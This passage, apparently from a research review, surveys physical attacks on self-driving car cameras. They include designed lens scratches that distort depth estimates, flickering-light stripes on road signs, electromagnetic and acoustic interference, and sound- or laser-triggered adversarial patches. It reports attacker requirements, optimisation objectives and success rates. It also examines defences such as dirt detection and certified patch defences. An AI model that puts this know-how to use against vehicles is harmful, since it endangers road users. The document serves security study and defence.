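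The streak stays in the same position relative to the light when the camera moves, according to *Toward Flare-Free Images* (2023). A streak from a headlight on the target vehicle therefore follows the vehicle across the image, unlike the dots on a lens sticker. Sunlight reflected from the bodywork or windscreen can have the same effect.

Someone viewing a recording might well mistake the streak for ordinary flare. Such streaks are common enough that *ISETHDR* (2024) includes them in simulated driving scenes, with varying amounts of dust and scratches on the lens.

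To design the scratches, the SLASH program predicts where a streak will appear. It projects the line of the scratch into the image and draws the streak along it, centred on the point closest to the light. The streak fades as the light gets farther from the line.

This is a considerable simplification. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) describes streaks that seem to radiate from the light source, and a grating spreads light perpendicular to its lines. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out diffraction, the effect that makes a grating work. The digital results depend on these simulated streaks, so the tests with real scratches are stronger evidence.

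### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs access to the camera once, for example while the vehicle is parked or being serviced, but can't adjust the scratches afterward. Drivers may not notice the tampering, as Laskov (2026) argues in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, an article about a newer attack that puts tape over a camera or lidar sensor.

The attacker also needs to know roughly how the camera is built and must be able to run the depth model, or a similar one, on test images. The method uses the model's distance estimates but not its gradients. It looks for the scratches $\theta$ that minimise

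$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\,d_i(\theta)$$

where $d_i$ is the estimated distance to the target vehicle in frame $i$. The attacker sets $s$ to $+1$ to make the vehicle seem closer and to $-1$ to make it seem farther away. The main tests used two scratches, each described by an angle and a position, so the search had only four numbers to adjust.

Even well-designed scratches work only if a suitable light produces a streak that overlaps the target. The target also has to be at about the same distance and angle as the vehicles used to design the scratches. The attacker doesn't control either condition, but the scratches are permanent, so both conditions may be met many times while the car is in use.

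### Results on recorded drives

The researchers added simulated streaks to 892 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and tested three depth models. They designed a separate pair of scratches for each sequence of 3 to 20 frames showing the same vehicle. The table gives the change in estimated distance as a percentage of the true distance. A negative figure means the model estimated the vehicle to be closer.

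| Depth model | Light | Random scratches, on average | Designed to look closer | Designed to look farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

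The largest shifts, 32% closer and 36% farther, are relative to the model's normal estimate, which already contains some error. At night, md4all overestimated distances by 13.9% even without an attack. It would place a car that is 30 metres away at about 34 metres without the attack and at about 24 metres with it, which is 18.5% less than the true distance.

Random scratches had a much smaller average effect, so the design of the scratches matters. An ordinary scratch could still be harmful, because if some random scratches make a car look closer and others make it look farther away, their effects partly cancel out in the average.

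These results also come from the same frames that the researchers used to design the scratches. In a separate test, they grouped vehicles by distance and direction, then designed scratches on some scenes in each group and tested them on others. The scratches kept 24% to 92% of their effect, averaging 61% across the 12 combinations of model, light and direction. At night, scratches that made vehicles look farther away to md4all kept 90% of their effect, but those that made them look closer kept only 43%, leaving a shift of 12.1%. That figure is a better guide than the 32.4% to what an attacker could expect, because they can't design a scratch for an encounter that hasn't happened yet.

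Small mistakes in making the scratches mattered less. In simulation, scratches that were 5 degrees off the intended angle kept at least 76% of their effect on MonoDepth2.

### Smaller shifts and missing vehicles in 3D detectors

The researchers also tested three detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. The largest shifts, 7.5% closer and 8.5% farther, both occurred at night with the detector OVM3D. The researchers suggest that these detectors resist the streak better because they use the typical sizes of vehicles, which limits how much a local disturbance can change the estimate.

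The attack made a detector miss between 5% and 8% of vehicles by day but fewer than 1% at night. The search penalised scratches that hid the target, since the attack was meant to change the target's estimated distance.

Scratches designed for a depth model had less predictable effects on the 3D detectors. In night tests, they hardly changed the estimated distances, but the detectors missed 13% to 52% of the vehicles. A missed vehicle could be more dangerous than one whose distance is wrong by a few per cent.

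Scratches designed for one depth model also affected others, but the attacker could no longer control whether vehicles appeared closer or farther away. Judging by the larger of the two shifts in each combination, scratches designed for another model always reduced the distances to vehicles estimated by MonoDepth2 and md4all, and increased those estimated by DCPI-Depth. An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses might therefore cause needless braking when trying to cause a collision, or the reverse.

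### Real scratches on a pair of cameras

For the physical tests, the researchers mounted two synchronised cameras on a tripod, one directly above the other. Both had the same kind of clear cover, but only one cover was scratched. They tested acrylic and glass covers, and designed the scratches using only the nuScenes recordings. The outdoor site had no lidar to measure the true distance, so they compared the estimates from the camera behind the scratched cover with those from the other camera.

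In the first test, a white SUV stood still while the researchers varied the angle of the light. The scratches made OVM3D place the SUV up to 10.7% too close by day and up to 16.9% too far at night. The effect was strong only at certain angles. When the headlights pointed straight at the camera, OVM3D missed the SUV in every frame from the scratched camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it missed the SUV in every frame from both cameras.

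In the second test, the SUV drove towards the tripod. The attack worked best when the SUV was about 15 to 30 metres away, and its effect peaked near 20 metres. In the strongest case, md4all by day, the estimated distance rose from about 20 metres to about 26.

An error that comes and goes like this also distorts the vehicle's apparent speed. Suppose a vehicle is approaching at 10 metres per second, and its estimated distance is correct at 30 metres, 6 metres too long at 20 metres and correct again at 15 metres. The vehicle would seem to approach at only 4 metres per second between 30 and 20 metres, then at 22 metres per second over the next 5 metres. A tracker might smooth out some of this or reject the later estimates as implausible, but the tests did not include a tracker.

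Two controls support the conclusion that the streaks caused the shifts:

- With clean covers on both cameras, their estimates differed by no more than about 1.5% by day. At night, the difference was 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for OVM3D, probably because the two cameras recorded slightly different flare from the headlights.
- With the scratched cover in place but the SUV's lights off at night, the average shift was 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for OVM3D, and neither camera lost the vehicle.

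Neither control used a randomly scratched cover, so the physical tests don't show how much of the effect came from the design of the scratches. The daytime tests give some evidence that the design mattered, because the scratches shifted OVM3D's estimate of the SUV's distance in the intended direction, whether closer or farther.

These tests measured only the models' estimates. The affected camera did not drive a vehicle, and there was no planner or brakes to respond to the estimates. The researchers also did not test a camera behind a windscreen. They calculate that increasing the gap between the scratch and the lens by about half would shorten the streak by 35%, and a windscreen adds its own curve and coatings, so their results apply mainly to cameras with an exposed lens or cover.

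### A second camera did not help

A stereo camera uses two lenses side by side and doesn't need to know how big objects are. It finds the same point in both images and calculates the distance from the sideways shift between them, called the disparity:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{\text{disparity}}$$

$B$ is the distance between the lenses. The calculation is wrong if the camera matches two points that don't correspond, which can happen when only one image contains a streak.

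The researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one side of an Intel RealSense stereo camera. In the area affected by the streak, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away. This was a large matching error, because a surface at 2 metres has more than ten times the disparity of one at 21 metres.

The test compared one scene with and without the scratched cover, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. Stereo cameras can also make matching errors with undamaged lenses, as Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Illusion of Depth* by placing repeating patterns in the scene.

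### Attempts to remove the streak's effect

The researchers tried protecting md4all with two programs that remove flare from an image and four general-purpose filters that brighten images, reduce noise or increase contrast. The table shows how far the scratches designed to make vehicles look farther away still shifted the distance estimate at night with these defenses in place.

| Processing before md4all | Remaining shift | Reported drawback |
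|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | |
| *Flare7K++* (flare removal) | 21.5% | Left part of the streak; about 170 milliseconds per frame, including md4all |
| MFDNet (flare removal) | 19.6% | Also removed headlights and a lamp; about 50 milliseconds per frame, including md4all |
| Zero-DCE (brightening) | 22.6% | |
| Retinexformer (brightening) | 15.9% | Shifted estimates by 7.8% even without an attack |
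| NAFNet (noise reduction) | 22.2% | |
| CLAHE (contrast) | 16.9% | Made the opposite attack stronger, from 32.4% to 37.8% closer |

Flare removal worked better by day, when it left roughly 30% to 45% of the shift. On its own, md4all needs only 14.6 milliseconds per frame. At 170 milliseconds per frame, a car could process about six frames per second and, at 30 mph, would travel more than 2 metres between them.

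Adversarial training did little against an attacker who could adapt to it. The researchers trained md4all further on images with random simulated scratches, then designed new scratches against the retrained model. At night, the new scratches shifted its distance estimates 33.5% closer or 20.2% farther, almost as much as before. The extra training also made the model less accurate at night without an attack, raising its average overestimate from 13.9% to 19.8%. Under the attack that makes vehicles look farther away, the total overestimate was 36.9% before the extra training and 40.0% after it.

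This is a demanding test, because an attacker can't redesign a scratch that is already on a car. If the manufacturer later updated the model, the old scratch might work less well or in the wrong direction. The paper reports results only for new scratches, so the benefit of such an update is unknown.

### Changing apparent size with an extra lens

*Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack, LensAttack, which puts an extra lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. The attack is designed to exploit apparent size as a cue to distance. A concave lens makes a vehicle look smaller, so a depth model should overestimate its distance, while a convex lens makes it look larger and therefore closer. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

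Simulations on MonoDepth2 show that apparent size is only part of the explanation. The last column below gives the distance the model would estimate if it used only apparent size.

| Change to the image | Estimate before | Estimate after | Expected from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image cropped to 80% and enlarged | 21.1 m | 16.4 m | 16.9 m |
| Whole image cropped to 60% and enlarged | 21.1 m | 14.0 m | 12.6 m |
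| Area around the vehicle enlarged 2 times | 24.7 m | 17.3 m | 12.3 m |
| Area around the vehicle enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 11.4 m | 8.2 m |
| Area around the vehicle shrunk to 80% | 14.0 m | 14.3 m | 17.5 m |
| Area around the vehicle shrunk to 60% | 14.0 m | 14.8 m | 23.3 m |

The model's distance estimates followed the change in size fairly closely when the whole image was resized, but hardly changed when only the area around the vehicle shrank. The second cue that van Dijk and de Croon describe, how far the vehicle's tyres are below the horizon, may explain this. Enlarging the whole image also moves the tyres farther below the horizon, so both cues indicate a shorter distance. Changing only part of the image can make the two cues indicate different distances.

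Zhou and colleagues then tested real lenses on a phone and on a camera mounted on the roof of a Chevrolet Bolt. They report an average error of 11.48% for the concave lenses and 29.84% for the convex ones. The error measures how far the model's estimates were from the distances that the optics predicted, not how far the lens moved the estimates, so a low error is good for the attacker.

In at least one important case, the lenses changed the distance estimated from the car's camera only slightly. With a vehicle 12 metres away, nine arrangements of concave lenses should have produced an average estimate of 14.2 metres, but the actual average was 12.0 metres, compared with 11.7 metres without a lens. The estimates differed from the expected values by 15.1% on average, and would have differed by 16.9% if the lenses had done nothing.

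The attack worked better on the phone. At the same distance, the strongest arrangement raised the estimate from 12.7 to 16.7 metres. One likely reason for the difference is that the added lenses were too small to cover the car camera's whole view. Convex lenses also blurred the picture, sometimes so much that an object detector could not find the vehicle, and the 29.84% average excludes those cases.

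In a simulated attack, a car crashed into a fire truck after the researchers changed the distances in the simulator's depth map. This shows that wrong distances can cause a crash, but not that a real lens would cause one.

An added lens is easier to notice than a scratch, and the researchers admit that their prototype is visible. A car could also detect the lens by its blur and warn the driver. In an example image, three standard methods separated the blurred area from the rest. A blur check would probably be less useful against SLASH, since the scratched cover hardly changed the estimates when the headlights were off.

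## Light, electromagnetic and sound interference with the camera sensor

SLASH works only after someone has scratched the camera's cover. Sensor interference often works without the attacker touching the vehicle at all.

### Blinding the camera with strong light

Each element of an image sensor has a maximum reading. Suppose the maximum is 1,000 units, and a pedestrian's coat sends 100 units of light to the camera while the wall behind it sends 200. If a lamp adds 950 units to both, both read 1,000, and the camera can't distinguish the coat from the wall. Software can't restore the difference because the sensor never recorded it. Weaker light, such as that from EvilEye's display, only reduces the contrast.

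Automatic exposure normally compensates for bright light by collecting less of it, but its range is limited and it takes time to adjust. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes early tests from 2015 and 2016 that exploited both weaknesses. In some tests, researchers used light too strong for the camera to compensate for, and in others they switched a light on and off so that the camera kept adjusting to a brightness that had already changed. The camera typically needed between one and six seconds to settle. A laser pointed directly at a camera blinded it for about three seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 40 metres.

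The lamp tests worked only from 0.5 to 2 metres away. A car at 30 mph covers two metres in 0.15 seconds, so a roadside lamp like this would have little time to affect the camera. The longest blinding, six seconds, came from a simulated evaluation with low-quality images.

### Flashing emergency lights

Flashing lights can cause errors even without an attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether emergency lights could help explain 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with red and blue lights, then ran the video through open-source object detectors.

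With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, the scores fluctuated, dropping below 0.4 for YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In one pair of images, SSD's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The light scatters inside the lens and changes the car's brightness and contrast from frame to frame, mainly in the dark. The researchers found the same effect in footage from the cameras of six other driver-assistance products. They also report that adding a tracker did not solve the problem.

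These tests used real vehicle cameras but not the manufacturers' own detection software, so they can't establish what caused the crashes. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this and say that driver distraction was a primary cause. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. An attacker could use such lights deliberately, but would have little control over which objects the car missed.

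### Why a flickering light leaves stripes

A rolling shutter starts exposing the top row of the image first, then each row below it slightly later. A light that flickers quickly can therefore be on for some rows and off for others.

A hypothetical camera has 1,000 rows. Each row starts collecting light 0.02 milliseconds after the one above and continues for 1 millisecond. A lamp repeatedly switches on for 2 milliseconds and off for 2 milliseconds. That is 250 flashes a second, too fast for a person to notice.

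| Row | When it collects light | Share of that time with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 ms | 100% |
| 50 | 1 to 2 ms | 100% |
| 75 | 1.5 to 2.5 ms | 50% |
| 100 | 2 to 3 ms | 0% |
| 150 | 3 to 4 ms | 0% |
| 175 | 3.5 to 4.5 ms | 50% |
| 200 | 4 to 5 ms | 100% |

The pattern repeats every 200 rows, so the image contains five bright bands with soft edges. If each row collected light for 4 milliseconds, every row would receive the same amount of lamplight and the bands would vanish. A red, green and blue lamp can produce coloured stripes in the same way.

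Earlier attacks used this effect by shining a laser into the lens. One caused a detector to miss up to 75% of objects, and another put a coloured stripe over a traffic light to disrupt colour recognition. Both required the attacker to aim the laser at a vehicle's camera.

### GhostStripe: stripes on a traffic sign

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, an attack that lights a traffic sign with a flickering LED lamp, so the attacker does not need to aim at the camera. The camera records coloured stripes across the sign, which looks normally lit to a person.

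Keeping the stripes in place is difficult. If the lamp's pattern repeats every 33.0 milliseconds but the camera starts a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds, the pattern shifts by 0.3 milliseconds per frame, which would move the stripes by 15 rows in the example camera. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. GhostStripe therefore matches the lamp's timing to the camera's frame rate, tracks the car from the roadside, and stretches the pattern to fit the sign.

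The researchers built two versions:

- The first needs no access to the vehicle. It holds the stripes roughly still but can't determine where on the sign they fall, so the attacker can't choose the wrong label.
- The second uses a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire to detect when each frame starts. The attacker can then place the stripes precisely and aim for a particular label. Someone would have to fit the sensor beforehand, for instance while servicing the car.

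In both versions, the attacker needs the camera's specifications and a copy of the sign classifier to test. The attacker must also either know the classifier's internals or be able to read its confidence scores.

Guo and colleagues tested a stop sign outdoors in partly cloudy weather, using a car driving at about 10 km/h with the camera from Baidu Apollo's reference hardware. In the table, "main wrong label" means the most common wrong label, except for the second version, where it means the chosen label, a sign giving the driver priority. Figures for the two full versions are white-box averages unless marked otherwise.

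| Attack | Any wrong label | Main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker without matched timing | 54.5% of frames | 22.4% of frames |
| First version | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Second version, without adjusting to the car's movement | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| Second version | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

In the first version's best run, 94% of frames received the same wrong label, which is the paper's headline figure. The second version's best run reached 97%. The first version's results varied widely, with a median of 96.8% for any wrong label but an average of 81.5%. Some runs must have gone much worse than the typical one, perhaps because the stripes fell in a less effective position. When the attacker had no access to the classifier's internals, the first version averaged 73.4% for any wrong label, and the second averaged 82.4% for the chosen label.

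The attack was weaker at long range. When the sign first came fully into view, the second version caused a wrong reading in 77.6% of frames, compared with more than 97% within 25 metres. A distant sign spans fewer rows of the image, which leaves less room for distinct stripes. The correct readings at long range could matter, because three of the four commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory after one brief detection.

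The attacker also can't produce every label. In stationary tests, the first version made the classifier misread a yield sign in 54.8% of frames with white-box access and in none without it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the sign's unusual triangular shape makes it harder to confuse with other signs.

Bright daylight weakens the stripes because it outshines the lamp. Darkness could also weaken the attack, because cameras use longer exposures in low light, which blur the stripes together. At the longest exposure in the laboratory tests, the second version never produced the chosen label. The attack may therefore work best between these extremes, although the researchers did not report a test at night.

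### Electromagnetic signals and coloured strips

The wires in an electronic circuit can pick up radio signals as an antenna does, and a strong enough signal corrupts the data the circuit carries. GlitchHiker, an attack published by Jiang and colleagues in 2023, uses this effect to disturb the image as it leaves the camera's sensor.

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the interference produces coloured strips. The camera sends each row of the image as a separate data packet, and the interference can cause packets to be lost. In a Bayer pattern, rows of red and green measurements alternate with rows of green and blue ones. When a row is missing, the next one takes its place, and the processor assigns its measurements to the wrong colours.

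A red area of a stop sign might have the values red 200, green 40 and blue 40. After one row of sensor data is lost, the processor reads a green measurement as red, so it records red as 40. It reads one blue measurement (40) and one red measurement (200) as green, and averages them to 120. It reads another green measurement as blue, so it records blue as 40. The red area therefore becomes dull green. Losing a second row would put the colours back in order, so the error can appear as a strip across the image.

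According to Liao and colleagues, Jiang's team showed that an attacker could put a device as small as a credit card near a car's camera and trigger it while the car was in operation. The attacker has to get the device close to the camera. In studies of such attacks, detectors have missed real objects and reported false ones.

### Real injection and simulated strips

To study how these strips would affect driving scenes, Liao and colleagues simulated them by applying the colour swap to selected rows of ordinary pictures. Recording thousands of attacked images would have required specialised equipment.

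Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against 300 images from an earlier study, which had re-photographed 100 general pictures at three levels of real electromagnetic interference. They added simulated strips to the original pictures, matching the number and position of the real strips, then compared how much the real and simulated versions reduced the accuracy of a dozen object detectors. The differences were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.37 to 0.95.

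That supports the simulation but doesn't prove the two kinds of image are equivalent, since a comparison of about a dozen detectors could miss a moderate difference. The colour swap may also leave out part of the effect. As described, it would not change a grey road, because red, green and blue are equal there in the finished picture. But the sensor's raw green measurements are usually higher than the red and blue ones, so a real strip could probably tint a grey road too.

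The researchers then added simulated strips to driving images from BDD100K, a public dataset, and tested three models that detect vehicles and mark where it is safe to drive. The table shows the relative fall in average precision for vehicle detection, averaged over the models.

| Scene | 1 to 6 strips | 7 to 12 strips | 13 to 20 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21.7% | 52.7% | 70.9% |
| City street | 10.3% | 35.8% | 59.3% |
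| Residential street | 11.8% | 37.8% | 60.9% |

Accuracy in marking the drivable area fell much less, by 12.5% to 13.7% with the most strips. The road is probably large enough to remain recognisable between the strips, whereas one strip can cover most of a distant car. Distance might also explain the larger effect on highways, where vehicles often appear small. Liao and colleagues suggest instead that a model relies on finer details in cluttered city streets, which makes it less sensitive to the strips.

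Small errors in the drivable area can still be serious. In one example, the model marked an oncoming traffic lane as safe to drive in. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that planned or followed a path from the altered images, so it is unknown how often such an error would cause a car to change lanes.

### How sound blurs an image

Some cameras use motion sensors to correct for shaking. When the sensor detects movement, a stabiliser shifts the lens or image sensor in the opposite direction. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to make a motion sensor register movement when the camera was still. The stabiliser then corrected for movement that had not happened, which blurred the image.

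A typical motion sensor contains a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate. The electronics measure the vibration only at intervals, so a fast vibration can look like a slow sway, much as fine stripes turn into broad bands in the Moiré injection attack. The stabiliser then responds to the apparent sway.

If this moves the image during the exposure, each pixel records an average of several parts of the scene. Leaving out the camera's brightness correction, the blurred image $u$ is

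$$u(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}v\big(i+\Delta_i(t),\,j+\Delta_j(t)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the sharp image, and $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the shifts in the two directions at time $t$. The attacker can influence the strength and direction of the blur but can't alter one object alone. A blur eight pixels long would badly distort a sign 20 pixels wide but barely affect one 200 pixels wide.

Blur alone may also be too weak for some goals. In a later test in *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023), blur alone hid a stop sign in at most 3.3% of frames in any stretch of 150. The attack also needs a camera whose stabiliser uses a motion sensor. The driving tests in *TPatch* used phones as the vehicle's cameras, so they are weak evidence about cars whose cameras have no such stabiliser. Research on acoustic attacks continues, most recently in *Giving AI a Headache* (2026).

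### A patch that sound switches on

Zhu and colleagues combined the blur with a printed patch, TPatch, which is designed to do nothing until sound blurs the target car's camera image. An ordinary adversarial patch affects every passing car, so someone may discover it before the target arrives.

The optimiser looks for a patch $p$ that works under blur but is harmless without it:

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{attack}}\big(\text{blurred image with }p\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{harmless}}\big(\text{unblurred image with }p\big)\Big]$$

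The first loss is small when the blurred patch causes the intended error, and the second is small when the detector's normal output stays correct. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals. Including weaker blurs in the second loss reduces the chance that ordinary vibration activates the patch. Two more terms keep the colours smooth and make the patch resemble a chosen picture, such as a cartoon character.

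Sound has a simpler role in this design than in Poltergeist. It only has to produce roughly the right blur, because the printed pattern determines which error occurs. One kind of patch goes on a stop sign to hide it from the detector, and another stands by the road to make the detector report a stop sign that isn't there.

The researchers drove a small autonomous vehicle towards the patches at 5 km/h. They placed the sound source next to the camera, on a vehicle following about a metre behind, or at the roadside. The table shows the roadside results. Each figure is the success rate over the best 50 consecutive frames of a recording. Recordings in the main tests had about 300 frames.

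| Distance from sound source to camera | Hiding a stop sign | Creating a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 100% |
| 5 m | 100% | 98% |
| 6 m | 100% | 74% |
| 7 m | 70% | 48% |

Scoring only the best frames makes the attack look more successful than it is. A patch that worked for 50 frames in a row and failed in the other 250 would score 100%, although it worked in only 17% of the frames.

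Normal driving rarely activated the patches. Averaged over three speeds, the activation rate was 0.6% for the hiding patch and 1.1% for the creating patch, again using the best stretch of frames. The highest speed tested was only 15 km/h, but in simulation the blur from driving at 40 to 60 km/h did not activate the patch either.

The hiding patches transferred unusually well to detectors they were not designed for. In the best 150 frames, they succeeded in 98.3% of frames on those detectors, compared with 64.2% for the patches that create a sign. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a patch on a stop sign damages features that every detector uses. Any sticker of that size might do some of the same damage once the image is blurred. The test with blur alone used a sign with no patch, so it can't separate the effect of the optimised pattern from that of covering part of the sign.

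### A laser trigger at longer range

In *L-HAWK*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the sound with a laser. Because the camera has a rolling shutter, the laser's pulses put a coloured stripe across the image, and the stripe activates the printed patch. A laser beam spreads much less than sound, so the attacker can stand farther away but has to keep the beam aimed at the camera.

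Laser light scatters inside the lens and makes the stripe uneven. The researchers photographed a dark cloth with the laser on and off and used the difference to model the stripe, much as Han and colleagues did with EvilEye's display. They then optimised the patch and the stripe together, which raised the average success rate in digital tests from 15.2% to 41.8%. Adding the measured stripe raised it to 94.4%.

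For a moving vehicle, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres for hiding and creating stop signs, compared with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch. The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the vehicle, but the patch was never more than 15 metres from the camera. Both success rates are for the best 50 consecutive frames at 5 km/h.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement in success rate, because TPatch was beyond its effective range at 7 metres. At 5 metres, TPatch's average success rate for the same two attacks was 99%. L-HAWK's clear advantage is that the attacker can stand farther away.

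Liu and colleagues also counted all usable frames as the vehicle drove at higher speeds from 15 metres to 1 metre from the patch. The third attack in the table changes how the detector classifies an object.

| Speed | Hiding a stop sign | Creating a stop sign | Changing an object's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

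The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of aiming the laser at a faster vehicle. They tested light levels only up to 2,237 lux, about a tenth of what Ma and colleagues measured in sunshine.

The patches that hid signs often worked on other detectors, but those that created signs were less reliable. At 5 km/h, patches built against either YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 never made Faster R-CNN detect a stop sign that wasn't there. Liu and colleagues point out that the green stripe itself probably helps to hide a sign by covering its red colour. Their physical tests switched the laser on and off only with the patch in place, so they don't show how often the stripe would hide an unaltered sign.

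### From a lost image to a chosen error

The attacks differ in how precisely the attacker can decide what goes wrong.

| Interference | Attacker's control over the result |
|---|---|
| Strong light | Can deny the camera a usable image |
| Electromagnetic strips | Can cause errors, mostly unpredictable ones in the simulated driving scenes |
| Sound alone | Can choose a blur within limits, but it affects the whole scene |
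| GhostStripe, first version | Can cause a fairly steady wrong label, but can't choose it |
| GhostStripe, second version | Can choose from the labels that stripes are able to produce |
| Patch with sound or a laser | Can choose the error when designing the patch, and the victim when triggering it |

Attackers need more preparation to control which error the system makes. They can blind a camera without knowing anything about the software behind it, and Zhu and colleagues note that a strong laser can even destroy the camera. To cause a specific error, an attacker needs the victim's detector or a close substitute, the same model of camera, and a way to make the disturbance appear in the right form. The hybrid attacks make the last requirement easier to meet by putting the detailed pattern in a patch, but the attacker then has to place the patch in the scene.

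A chosen error also has to last long enough to affect the vehicle. At 5 km/h, both hybrid attacks could hide a stop sign for nearly all of 150 frames, or five seconds. One tracker setting cited by Jia and colleagues keeps an object for only 60 frames without a detection. At 50 km/h, the L-HAWK test had only 25 usable frames. A tracker with that setting would still keep tracking a sign it had detected from more than 15 metres away, but it could accept a false sign after six frames.

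## Defences against corrupted camera images

Some defences against these attacks check the lens for dirt or damage, and some check the image for suspicious areas. Others compare the detected objects with earlier frames, a map or another sensor. No single check covers every attack. For example, a lens check cannot find an altered road sign, and a map of road signs cannot reveal that a pedestrian is only a projection on the road.

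### Blocked and dirty lenses

Production cars already check for mud and snow on their cameras, since carmakers have to deal with these even without attacks. According to the 2025 owner's manual for the Nissan Leaf, the car displays a warning and switches off traffic sign recognition when dirt, ice or another object covers the windscreen in front of the camera. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* describes a similar message for an obstructed or blinded camera, and lists stickers among the things that can impair automatic parking. In *Cleaning a Camera*, Tesla asks owners to keep the lens free of dirt and damage. An owner who cleans the lens by hand could find a sticker that the software missed.

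In *SoilingNet* (2019), Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo described an early neural network for detecting dirt on the lenses of cameras mounted outside the vehicle. They distinguished opaque dirt from transparent dirt, which is harder to detect because the background remains partly visible (*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, 2022).

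Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to label every pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. The best network in their main comparison labelled 94.0% of pixels correctly. An older method that labels small tiles scored 87.4%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the older method used a much larger version of the dataset that is not public.

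An average of 94% is also weak evidence of how well a network would detect translucent stickers. Transparent dirt accounts for about 12% of the dataset's pixels, so a network could mislabel half of them, get everything else right and still score 94%. The labels are unreliable too. Among 5,000 images, Beránek and colleagues found 685 with obvious errors, 519 with ambiguous labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. They did not clean up the labels in the test set, so the score partly measures agreement with doubtful labels.

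Zolfi and colleagues designed a lens sticker that had a maximum opacity of 40% and left most of the image clear. A warning sensitive enough to detect it might also go off in drizzle. But the attacker can't make the sticker much fainter, because at 10% opacity it hardly affected the detection of stop signs. Some cameras have a cleaning system that sprays water on the lens. A car with one could check for marks that stay in exactly the same place after several cleanings, since these are unlikely to be rain.

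Scratches are harder to find because they may have no visible effect until a headlight shines through them. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds simulated scratches, dirt and water blur to driving recordings, so developers can test how well their software handles them. Passing such a test would be weak evidence of protection against SLASH, because its designed scratches shifted distance estimates much more than random ones did on average.

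A camera system can fail to detect poor visibility even without an attacker. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine.

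In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognise and how long it takes to alert the driver. The investigation concerns weather and light, not tampering, but a car that misses ordinary glare is unlikely to reliably detect a lens attack that resembles glare.

### Keeping detail under a bright lamp

A better sensor can prevent some damage to the image. Kühr and colleagues showed on a hardware testbed that high dynamic range imaging, which can combine exposures of different lengths, reduces the effect of blinding attacks.

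In the earlier example, a lamp added 950 units of light to a coat that sent 100 and a wall that sent 200, so both totals exceeded the sensor's maximum of 1,000. An exposure a quarter as long would record about 263 for the coat and 288 for the wall, so the camera could distinguish them again. If the lamp added 20,000 units, even an exposure 32 times shorter would record 628 and 631, a difference that noise could easily hide. High dynamic range therefore means the attacker needs a stronger or closer light, but it doesn't rule out blinding.

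### Removing a patch

An adversarial patch often has sharper edges or stronger colours than its surroundings. Patch-removal defences look for areas like this and smooth or cover them before the detector processes the image.

Real road signs also have sharp edges and strong colours, so a program that removes too much could hide the sign itself. An attacker who knows about the defence can optimise a smoother pattern, and the soft dots of a lens sticker have no sharp edges to remove. Smoothing also did little against JackZebra, though the setting tested may have been too weak.

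### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified patch defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever its pattern. One method, derandomised smoothing, runs a classifier many times on the same image. Each run hides everything except a narrow vertical band, and the method outputs the most common label.

If the bands are $b$ columns wide and one starts at every column, a patch $p$ columns wide can touch at most

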